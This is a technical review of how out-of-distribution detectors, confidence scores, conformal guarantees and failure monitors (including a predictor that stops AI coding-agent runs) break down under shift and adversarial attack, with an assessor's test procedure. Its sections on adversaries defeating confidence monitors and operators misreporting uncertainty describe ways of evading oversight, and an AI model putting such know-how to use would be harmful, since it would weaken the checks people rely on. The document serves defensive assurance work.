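Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual out-of-distribution detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Most of these detectors reuse a classifier that has only learned to tell its own classes apart, and rely on either distance in feature space or the class scores. But an image from a new source can have features similar to those of the training images and one class score well above the rest, so these detectors can miss it.

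Li and colleagues' simplest example is a small network that learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs and measured how far each image's features were from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. This distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost entirely.

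To find out how much a better detector could achieve, the researchers built an "oracle". They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't get the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the harder test sets. With a much larger network, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect.

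Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That claim is a little too strong, because their oracle could only draw a straight boundary between the two groups, and a more flexible classifier might do better. The comparison with real detectors doesn't depend on this point. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated the unfamiliar images, the distance method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others. A detector tuned on one collection of unfamiliar images may therefore perform better in testing than in use.

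Detectors based on class scores confuse images that are hard to label with images from an unfamiliar source. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so the classifier has low confidence in their labels even though they come from the same collection as its training data. These detectors could barely tell such photographs from images of new categories, with an AUROC of about 0.6. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks.

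The common repairs also have problems. Developers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of images outside its classes, but in one experiment this cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions. They can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues did this for a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but did badly on hamsters and mice. Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by disagreement between networks, but more training data from the familiar classes reduces that disagreement even when unfamiliar inputs remain just as common.

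A model of how likely each input is under the training data isn't enough either, though it seems closer to what is needed. Suppose the inputs are single numbers. Familiar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 0, unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, so a detector based on it treats them alike, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. This detector has an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging the largest numbers achieves 0.921, but choosing that rule requires knowing that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

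### Predicting errors instead of origins

A safety engineer could reply that the car needs a warning when the recogniser's answer is wrong, regardless of where the image came from. It may well need one for a confusing image from a familiar street, but not for an unfamiliar image that the recogniser reads correctly. On this view, a low score for a photograph with two possible labels looks like a success. Li and colleagues accept part of this, noting that for mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, users often want a model that keeps working more than they want a warning.

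The reply is right about what a monitor is for, but it doesn't help with new classes. A network that can't output the correct class gets every image of that class wrong, so detecting the new class and predicting the error are the same task. If the unfamiliar images belong to new classes, the 60% that passed the detectors are all unflagged errors.

A good error predictor could still work under an input shift without recognising the shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) test this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 image networks, eight of which had been trained on such images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. At each level, they rejected the 10% of outputs with the lowest confidence scores and measured the gain in accuracy among the rest. As severity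 increased, the gain fell to zero, and for a few networks it became slightly negative.

That result is less bad than it sounds, because a very inaccurate classifier can gain little from rejecting 10% of its outputs. If accuracy is 15%, even a perfect ranking would raise it only to 16.7%. The average selective-classification gap is a fairer measure because it compares the real ranking with a perfect one over all acceptance rates. At accuracy *a*, a random ranking has an average gap of about −*a* ln *a*. The table compares this with the gaps that Lehmann and colleagues measured.

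| Condition | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from rejecting 10% | Average gap | Average gap of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

On clean images, the gap was about a quarter of the random gap. It rose to about half under moderate cloud (level 3) and about 70% under the heaviest cloud. These ratios are rough because they use averages over networks and datasets, but they show that the scores became much worse at predicting errors as errors became common. The cloud was simulated, and at the worst level it covers the whole image. An operator could screen out such images by other means, so the loss at level 3 matters more in practice.

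Repairs that used only clean images did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling left the calibration error of the satellite-trained networks at 0.40 under moderate cloud. A different type of classifier, which represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The 16 networks' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07), so a developer who picks the best-calibrated network on clean images learns very little about which one to trust in bad weather.

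Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for warnings in the network's features instead of its confidence score. But in their own measurements, the simulated damage changed the features of the satellite-trained networks less than those of the other networks, yet the satellite-trained features lost just as much useful information. A distance-based monitor would therefore have less to detect in those networks. The evidence is a correlation across 15 networks, so it doesn't establish the cause.

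### Moving a monitor to a new task, agent or question set

A monitor can also face a new task or a new system. Podolinsky and colleagues used *Learn then Test* to limit their robot probe's false alarms and its missed or late warnings. On new episodes of familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the procedure approved a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on missed or late warnings held in 57% to 90% of such runs, depending on the target. These percentages are imprecise because each target had only 14 runs, and the procedure approved no threshold in 4 to 7 of them.

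The warnings also became less useful. Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures that the probe caught in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. This average fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on tasks that required a new skill. On a real robot, it fell from 47.6% to 25.8%, not far above the roughly 20% expected from random alarms. Changing the alarm threshold cannot fix this, because the probe has become worse at ranking failures above successes.

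*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor that reads an AI coding agent's log and stops the run once its score for success or failure reaches 95%, to avoid finishing runs whose outcome is already clear. Using ten agents and 500 programming tasks, Cao trained the predictor on some agents and applied it to others. Of the GPT-5 mini runs it stopped with a success score of at least 95%, only 78% had succeeded.

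Part of such a gap can come from prevalence, since a less successful agent makes every prediction of success less likely to be right. The standard correction multiplies the odds of success by

*r* = [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

where π is the success rate. If half of the runs succeeded in training but only 20% do for the new agent, *r* is 0.25. A score of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.75 to 1, or 83%. This correction reduced the average excess confidence in predictions of failure from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For GPT-5 mini's predicted successes, it only reduced the excess from 18.6 to 14.2 points, so something besides prevalence was wrong. Cao used the true success rates of the new agents, which an operator would first have to estimate. In the lung-cancer triage study, correcting for a changed death rate left more of the high-risk patients without review.

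Cao also tested whether this kind of failure was widespread by applying one predictor to two new agents at a time and comparing the errors in its scores. The typical difference was 1.8 percentage points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures, both below the 5-point threshold that Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. But whichever other agents were in the training data, the predictor was overconfident by about 14 points on predicted successes for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 on predicted failures for Claude Opus 4.6. On a second set of tasks, the Claude Opus 4.6 pattern did not reappear, and the GPT-5 mini pattern could not be checked because the predictor never stopped a run in that case. An average over agents would hide both patterns, which is a good reason to check the predictor on each new agent before relying on it.

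Salem and colleagues took a threshold calibrated on the difficult MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions and applied it to the easier ARC Challenge. Llama's acceptance rate was 28.8%, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was calibrated on ARC itself. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, it was zero. The old threshold was too strict for the new questions, so usable answers were rejected. It was too lenient when they changed the prompt to make Qwen reason step by step, and 20.3% of accepted answers were wrong, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also lowered the acceptance rate from 67% to 36%.

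### How many new examples a threshold needs

The direct remedy is to recalibrate with labelled examples from the new conditions, but a handful is not enough. Salem and colleagues found that Llama accepted no answers on ARC when they calibrated it with 25 new examples, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 are too few to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%.

The reason is the same as for the failure-rate tests. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 25 correct answers in a row would be 0.9²⁵, or 7.2%. A 95% confidence level requires this chance to be no more than 5%. With 28 answers it is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%, so 29 is the minimum. A single error raises the minimum to 46. Only accepted answers count, so a model that accepts 70% of questions needs about 41 labelled examples to get 29 accepted ones.

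In the experiment, Llama's acceptance rate rose to 28% with 50 new examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro examples to the 500 new ones lowered the rate to 42%, because the old data shifted the threshold towards a value suited to the wrong conditions. Old examples help only if someone can work out how much weight to give each one.

### Reweighting the old data

Reweighting gives each old example a weight equal to how much more common its type of input has become:

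*w*(*x*) = (frequency of *x* in use) / (frequency of *x* in the calibration data).

In the fog example, 1,000 of the 10,000 images were foggy. The recogniser was wrong on 11% of the foggy images and 1% of the clear ones, or 2% overall. If 30% of images in use are foggy, each foggy image gets a weight of 3 and each clear one a weight of about 0.78. The weighted error rate is 4%, which is the rate to expect in the new conditions.

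Unequal weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size is

*n*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

which is about 6,900 here instead of 10,000. If the calibration data had contained only 10 foggy images, each would have a weight of 300, and the effective sample size would be about 110. If it had contained none, no weighting could supply the missing information.

The method assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed and that the weights are right. Developers normally have to estimate the weights from unlabelled images. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, worked out what the errors cost. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, their limit on the error rate in use has the form

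α + Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Here Δ_w is the average error in the weights, Δ_s is half the difference between the highest and lowest error rates across inputs, Δ_shift measures any change in the relation between inputs and answers, and η is a margin for chance.

In the fog example, suppose the developers estimate that 20% of images in use are foggy when the true share is 30%. The average error in the weights is then 0.2. The recogniser's error rates in fog and clear weather differ by 10 percentage points, so Δ_s is 0.05, and the product of the two is 0.01. This matches the developers' actual mistake, since they would predict an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 4%. If the recogniser were equally accurate in both conditions, errors in the weights would not affect the prediction.

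Estimating Δ_shift requires labelled cases from use. Lou and Luo warn that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety." They also found that a method that ignored the shift missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because more data from the old conditions gave a more precise estimate of the wrong error rate.

### Certify or refuse

A procedure can also end without approving any threshold. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that approves a threshold only if the data can support guaranteeing both a selective risk of at most α and an acceptance rate of at least β under the new conditions.

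The guarantees on error rate and acceptance rate require different data. Estimating how often accepted outputs are wrong takes labelled examples from the old conditions, weighted to reflect the new ones, while estimating how many outputs the system would accept takes unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. When a target is close to the limit of what the system can achieve, halving the margin between them requires about four times as much data.

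The rule assumes a fixed upper limit on the weights, which measure how many times as common each type of input becomes after the shift. Liu and colleagues proved that if nothing else is known about the weights, no general procedure works, however much data is available. Their practical version requires developers to divide the inputs into categories beforehand and assume that the weight is constant within each category. An engineer who divides images into foggy and clear must therefore assume that the fog in use is like the fog in the calibration data.

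Liu and colleagues tried the rule in 1,024 simulated settings. It approved a threshold in 583 of them with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. They recorded no violations in either group. A simple method that treated its estimates as exact had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. With estimated weights, the rule avoided violations largely because it almost never approved a threshold. It also approved none when they applied it to a question-answering system moved from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to questions about news articles. When the rule approves no threshold, developers at least learn before deployment that they need more data or a better signal.

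### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Both the conditions and the model may change after deployment. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital that runs its own medical language model and updates it every week. Its contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The hospital wants this limit to hold at every moment rather than on average over a year.

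Their method works like a series of bets. For each candidate threshold, it keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each output that the threshold would accept multiplies the total by

1 − λ(*e* − α),

where *e* is 1 if the output fails the check and 0 if it passes. The method sets the size of the bet, λ, before the result arrives. If the true failure rate at that threshold is α or higher, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The method therefore approves a threshold once its total reaches 1/δ, and uses the loosest approved threshold.

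With a limit of 5% and a fixed bet of 0.5, each pass multiplies the total by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. Approving one threshold at 95% confidence requires a total of 20, which takes 122 passes in a row. One failure cancels the gain from about 26 passes. A test with a fixed number of cases would need only 59 passes, but its result would be valid only at the planned end. The extra cases let the hospital check the total after every answer without weakening the guarantee. Khosravi and Huo adjust the bet as results come in and divide δ among 15 thresholds.

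The guarantee has limits that matter for a contract. It bounds the failure rate among released answers by 5% plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released, so the early failure rate can exceed 5%. The bound also includes an allowance for drift, and someone has to set a limit on that drift in advance. Every output needs a quick and reliable verdict, which a car that misses a stop sign usually doesn't get, and the guarantee covers only the mistakes that the check can find. The method is most useful when the verdict comes after release, because with an earlier verdict the hospital could block the answers that fail.

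### Testing batches of inputs

A signal that is nearly useless for one image can still show, across many images, that conditions have changed. The detector that separated dogs from familiar images had an AUROC of 0.537. If we compare a batch of *n* independent images with a much larger set of familiar ones, the AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(1/(12*n*)). For 1,000 images this is 0.009, so the AUROC for a batch of only dogs would be four standard deviations above 0.5. If only one image in ten were a dog, the AUROC would be about 0.504, and we would need roughly 100,000 images for an equally clear result.

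Batches can also show a change in prevalence. Suppose the recogniser reports a stop sign in 90% of images that contain one and 1% of those that don't. If *q* is the share of images with a report, the share that actually contain a stop sign is

π = (*q* − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01).

A rise in reports from 1.9% to 5.5% of images would mean that the share of images containing stop signs had risen from 1% to 5%. This assumes that the recogniser still detects 90% of stop signs and still wrongly reports one in 1% of images without them. In fog, it may detect a smaller share of the signs, and the calculation would then underestimate how common they are.

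A batch test doesn't identify which outputs are wrong or show that the failure rate has risen. It also takes time, so it can't protect against a short change or the first failures of a lasting one. Like the failure-rate tests, it requires independent images. Repeating the test also causes false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, engineers can instead use a running total like Khosravi and Huo's.

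### A test procedure for an assessor

An assessor can turn these results into a series of checks.

1. List the changes that could happen inside the operating domain, such as new seasons, cameras, districts, sign designs and software versions. Sort them into the four kinds of shift, and write down which signal should notice each one.
2. Collect test data for each change. Hold out whole groups, such as every image from one region or one camera, instead of random images from all of them. Use simulated damage at several levels only where real examples are unavailable.
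3. Keep the recogniser, the signal and the threshold exactly as they will be in use. For each change, count the failures, the failures that the signal flagged, the undetected failures and the acceptance rate. A combined figure for all changes could hide a bad result in one of them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on undetected failures for each change. For the stop-sign target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, this takes about 4,600 images per condition with no undetected failures. If there are too few, record the result as unknown.
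5. Compare the signal's ranking with both a perfect and a random one at the same accuracy. This shows whether a poor result comes from the signal or from a recogniser that fails on nearly everything.
6. Test new classes separately, using classes that the developers did not use to choose or tune the detector. Count every confident answer as an undetected failure.
7. If the developers rely on reweighting, ask for the effective sample size and for labelled cases from the new conditions. Without such cases they have no evidence that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged.
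8. Mix known shares of changed inputs into ordinary batches, and record how many inputs the batch test needs before it raises an alarm. Multiply the rate of undetected failures by that number to estimate how many would occur first.
9. Where the signal fails or the result is unknown, exclude those conditions from the operating domain or give the signal no credit there in the safety argument.

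## Checking the signal against an adversary

An adversary is someone who chooses or alters inputs to make a system fail. Weather and new road signs also change a recogniser's inputs, but only an adversary targets its weaknesses. Suppose a recogniser misses 100 of 100,000 stop signs in testing. Someone who can present one of those 100 images at will can make it fail every time, even though the measured error rate of 0.1% is still correct for ordinary roads.

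A calibrated score of 98% means that about 98% of predictions with that score are correct, provided the inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An adversary could pick only inputs from the other 2%. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, and Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that it no longer holds under attack. Reweighting the calibration data to match a new input distribution doesn't help either, because an adversary can make a rare input as common as they like.

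*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) showed that an adversary can make confidence scores unreliable without changing accuracy, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### False reassurance and false alarm

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims an adversary may have. The first is to make the system accept outputs that it should hand to a person. This false reassurance threatens safety, because a missed stop sign with a high trust score is an undetected failure. The second is to make good outputs look doubtful, so that a car keeps braking unnecessarily or a hospital orders needless tests. These false alarms threaten availability, and they can also threaten safety if reviewers start to ignore them.

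A stricter threshold makes it harder for an attacker to cause false reassurance but easier to cause false alarms. Monitoring creates another vulnerability. Emde and colleagues note that operators may withdraw a model when its calibration looks abnormal, so an attacker who can disturb the calibration can force a working system out of service.

### An operator who misreports uncertainty

The adversary is sometimes the model's operator. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender whose model abstains when its confidence is low, which sends the applicant to a burdensome review. A dishonest lender could make the model report low confidence for people it doesn't want to serve. Because the lender never formally refuses them, a regulator who counts refusals sees nothing wrong. Checking accuracy doesn't help either, because the manipulation doesn't make the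 model's answers less accurate. In an experiment on loan data, accuracy was 91.7% before the manipulation and 91.8% after.

A calibration check can expose the lender, because the affected outputs are right much more often than their scores indicate. But the lender won't hand over its model, and the auditor can't trust the lender to report its scores accurately. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about hidden data without revealing the data.

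1. The lender commits to one model, which it cannot swap during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases.
3. The lender proves that its scores for these cases come from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by score and measures the calibration error in each bin.
5. The auditor learns only whether the error in every bin is below a published tolerance.

The reference cases must include enough people from the targeted group. Suppose one bin contains 200 other applicants with a score of 60%, and the model is right about 120 of them. If the bin also contains 20 people from the targeted group with the same score, and the model is right about 19 of them, the bin's accuracy is 63% and the model will probably pass. With 200 people from that group and 190 right answers, the accuracy is 78% and the problem is obvious. An auditor who suspects discrimination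 against a particular group should therefore audit that group separately.

Computing time is the other obstacle. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a standard image network, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per image, or 39 days for 10,000 images.

A failed audit doesn't prove intent, since models also become miscalibrated by accident. A pass applies only to the committed model, so someone still has to check that customers get their decisions from that model. The audit also detects scores that are too high. A manufacturer whose car abstains too often is more likely to be tempted to raise scores than to lower them.

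### Proofs that cover every small change

The strongest claim against outsiders is a proof that no change within a stated limit causes a failure. For images, the limit is often a maximum change ε to each pixel:

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

A program called a verifier either proves that no altered image *x*′ within this limit breaks a given property, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

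The property can be the absence of an undetected failure. Suppose the system accepts outputs with a softmax score of at least 90%. With two classes, "no stop sign" reaches 90% when its logit exceeds the other by ln 9, or about 2.2. For an image that contains a stop sign, the verifier therefore has to rule out

*z*(no stop sign) − *z*(stop sign) ≥ 2.2.

If a change hides the sign but leaves the difference below 2.2, the system flags the output. Ruling out false alarms requires another proof that no permitted change pushes a right answer's score below 90%.

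Each proof covers one image, but an engineer can combine proofs with the earlier failure count to bound the rate of undetected failures. She runs the verifier on 100,000 randomly sampled stop-sign images and counts every image without a proof as an undetected failure. If there are fewer than 149, the rate of undetected failures is below 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, even if an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image.

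Few networks used in practice are likely to pass such a test soon. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The competition allows six hours per set of problems, which is 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100 images. At that limit, 100,000 images could take 250 days on one machine, and some might still have no result.

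The difficulty is partly fundamental. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifying a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers that always reach an answer can take exponentially long, while faster ones use approximations and may fail to prove a true property.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while the software in the car rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The organisers tightened this rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues say results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software used.

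A weaker claim is that a network keeps its answer under nearly all random disturbances. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) warns that the noise distribution behind such claims may not match real use. The claim also does not protect against an adversary, who can choose one of the rare disturbances that change the answer. Levy and Perl's aviation certificate has the same limitation because it also relies on random disturbances.

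### Bounds on prediction sets and calibration

Robust conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee within a stated limit by making the prediction sets larger. The earlier road-sign example had 80% coverage with a threshold of 0.65. The set for one image contained "stop" and "no entry" but not "give way", which had a conformal score of 0.9.

Suppose no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.3. A right answer that scored at most 0.65 on the original image then scores at most 0.95 on the altered one. Raising the threshold to 0.95 therefore keeps coverage at 80% or more, but the example set now contains all three types, so it gives the car very little information.

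A tight limit on how far the scores can move is hard to find. Formal verification takes a lot of computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing averages the results for many noisy copies of the image, which multiplies the computation for every prediction. Massena and colleagues use networks designed so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. This makes the limit easy to calculate, and the method worked on ImageNet with almost no extra computation.

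Massena and colleagues also offer an audit for systems that keep ordinary prediction sets. It uses a separate labelled dataset to calculate how low coverage could fall at every attack strength. The data need to be separate to avoid a form of overfitting, which they found had undermined an earlier published guarantee.

Two other methods need less computation but come with conditions. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image, but its guarantee holds on average over the noise, and an adversary can break that guarantee if the noise is fixed. The system must therefore generate fresh noise that outsiders can't predict. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on attacked images instead, which keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack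 strengths. An engineer who uses this method has to justify that range.

For the scores themselves, Emde and colleagues calculate the worst possible Brier score. They start from a network whose answers provably stay the same within the limit, and whose score for each image *i* provably stays between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. The worst case gives every right answer its lowest score and every wrong answer its highest:

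worst Brier score = (1/*N*) × [Σ over right answers (1 − *l*ᵢ)² + Σ over wrong answers *u*ᵢ²].

A right answer with a score of 0.9 normally adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. If an adversary can lower that score to 0.7, the answer adds 0.09 instead. The bound found for the expected calibration error is only approximate.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) estimate a limit on the calibration error in each bin of scores for medical images by adding the error measured on unaltered images, a margin for sampling, and an estimate of how far the scores could move. The limit held in 90% to 99% of bins on familiar kinds of image, but in only 23% to 57% on shifted data for one type of network.

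These limits are not proven, because the score's slope may be steeper near the original image than at the image itself, where the estimate of movement measures it, and because the sampling margin doesn't cover new errors caused by the attack. The limits were also typically 0.3 to 0.6 away from the actual calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to support a strict safety target.

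### What adversarial training does to confidence scores

Adversarial training is the standard practical defence. Developers train the network on deliberately altered images with the correct labels, so that it learns to resist such changes. This training usually makes the network less confident, which gives some protection against false reassurance. Ledda and colleagues attacked 23 adversarially trained networks to try to raise their confidence, and only nine had confidence scores that were too high on average afterwards.

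Adversarial training can reduce calibration error under attack, but it can also increase the error when there is no attack. Emde and colleagues found that on ImageNet, the worst calibration error under attack was 47% for an ordinary network and about 14% for an adversarially trained one. On a set of small photographs, however, the adversarially trained network had an error of 21% before any attack, higher than the ordinary network's 19% under attack.

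Low average confidence also doesn't ensure that wrong answers score lower than right ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares training methods by the share of all images that are undetected failures, averaged over every acceptance rate. The table averages the paper's results for small photographs over four ways of preparing the training data.

| Training method | Right answers under attack | Undetected failures, ordinary images | Undetected failures, attacked images |
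|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| IKL-AT, a stronger method from 2024 | 56% | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| EV-AT, their own method | about 56% | 2.5% | 10.6% |

IKL-AT did better than standard adversarial training under attack but had more undetected failures on ordinary images, which are far more common in driving. EV-AT, which trains the network to keep its answer and uncertainty stable when the image changes, improved on both. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) also reports higher accuracy and lower calibration error under strong attack for a model that matches images with text.

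This is progress, but even the best of these networks gets more than four in ten attacked images wrong. A network can avoid many of these errors by abstaining, but only if it rejects most of the images. Three strong earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of images under attack while keeping errors to 5% of accepted outputs.

Out-of-distribution flags are also vulnerable to attack. Ledda and colleagues tested six adversarially trained networks on images from new classes. Under attack, the AUROC for detecting those images fell from about 0.83 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks. It fell to 0.35 for the sixth, which means that images from new classes tended to look more familiar to the network than images from known ones.

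All these figures come from particular attacks. A failed attack means only that one search found no harmful change, whereas a proof rules out any harmful change within the limit. Massena and colleagues note that some popular defences failed once researchers tried more sophisticated attacks.

### Restricting who can supply inputs

Keeping adversaries away from the inputs is often easier than making a network resist their attacks. A camera in a locked factory cell sees only the parts the factory puts in front of it. A hospital can use digital signatures to check that a scan came from its own scanner and that nobody has altered it since.

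These controls protect only part of the input's path to the model. A signature shows that an image is what the camera recorded, but a car's camera will also record a road sign that someone has altered. A public chatbot has even less protection, because anyone can write its input. Access controls also need evidence that they work, such as records of who can reach the equipment and tests of whether the operator would notice tampering.

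### Writing the threat into the safety argument

The safety argument should state which adversaries it covers, in enough detail for an assessor to check whether the evidence fits. For the stop-sign recogniser, a draft might look like this.

| Part of the assumption | Draft for the stop-sign recogniser |
|---|---|
| Who might interfere | Members of the public, but not the manufacturer's staff |
| What they can reach | Signs and their surroundings, but not the camera or its data |
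| Largest change covered | ε for each pixel |
| Harm covered | A missed sign with a score above the threshold |
| Evidence | Proofs for a random sample of images, and tests of the camera's security |
| When to review it | After any software update or any report of a new attack |

This draft has a serious gap. The proofs are valid, but they don't cover the people named in the first row. Someone who can reach a sign can put a sticker on it, which changes some pixels by much more than ε.

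A simple calculation shows how much the gap matters. Let *q* be the share of stop signs that an adversary has altered, *p*₀ the limit on undetected failures for ordinary signs, and *p*₁ the limit for altered ones. The overall rate is at most

(1 − *q*)*p*₀ + *q**p*₁.

If no evidence covers the attack, *p*₁ has to be 1 in the argument. With *p*₀ = 0.001 and a target of 0.002, the system can then tolerate tampering with about 1 sign in 1,000. A proof that covered the attack and reduced *p*₁ to 0.2 would raise that to about 1 in 200.

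Past records are a poor guide to *q*, which may be zero for years and then jump when someone publishes an attack that works on every car with the same software. An argument that relies on attacks being rare therefore needs a reason why they will stay rare, such as a physical barrier.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term assurance "credit" for how far an argument relies on the trustworthiness of an AI component, and in their strictest approach the component gets none. A per-prediction signal should get no credit against an adversary in any of these cases:

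- The adversary can make changes outside the limit that the proofs or tests cover.
- The only evidence comes from ordinary data, random noise or attacks that didn't target the signal.
- The bound depends on an approximation that nobody has justified for this network.
- The operator gains from misreporting the signal, and nobody independent has audited it.

The signal can stay in the system because it still catches ordinary errors. But in the assurance argument, developers have to assume that it will miss every failure the adversary causes, and show that something else meets the target, such as a guard that doesn't use the model's inputs.

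## Deciding what the system does when an output is flagged

Flagging an output reduces risk only if the system responds in time with something safer than using that output. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) makes this a condition for letting a classifier abstain in a critical system. For example, a car can reject an uncertain reading of a road sign if it still has room to read the sign again or brake.

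Or works out how much room a warehouse robot needs:

stopping distance = *v*τ + *v*² / (2*a*) + margin,

where *v* is the speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres. If a pallet blocks its view and only 0.8 metres of floor are certain to be clear, the robot should not carry out the planned movement, however high the planner's confidence score.

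The delay includes everything that happens between the flag and the response. If the robot keeps moving for two seconds while a person decides what to do, it needs another 2.4 metres.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Time needed | Cost of a false alarm | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler, proven channel | A fraction of a second if the channel is already running | Poorer performance for a while | The channel may lack information that the AI component had |
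| Slow down | Little, because any reduction in speed helps | Delay | A vehicle behind may run into one that brakes unexpectedly |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds for someone who is watching, minutes or hours for someone with a queue | Attention that the next flag may need | The person may misread the situation |
| Stop safely | Enough for the full stopping distance, plus a place to stop | Lost service | The stopped vehicle may block others |

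For the stop-sign recogniser, the simpler channel could be the car's map, which is available immediately but lacks temporary signs. Slowing down for another look also shortens the car's stopping distance. At 1.0 metre per second, the warehouse robot needs only 0.76 metres to stop, so it can continue and perhaps see past the pallet.

A person who takes over can make things worse. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737 at Kegworth in England, in which 47 people died. The left engine had failed and smoke filled the cabin. On earlier models of the 737, smoke in the cabin would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so the pilots shut that engine down, even though several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the left one.

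Whether a stop is safe depends on the system. Zoppi and colleagues give the example of railways, where a component that sends no data for several cycles counts as faulty and the system stops it. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so its designers need a response that keeps it flying.

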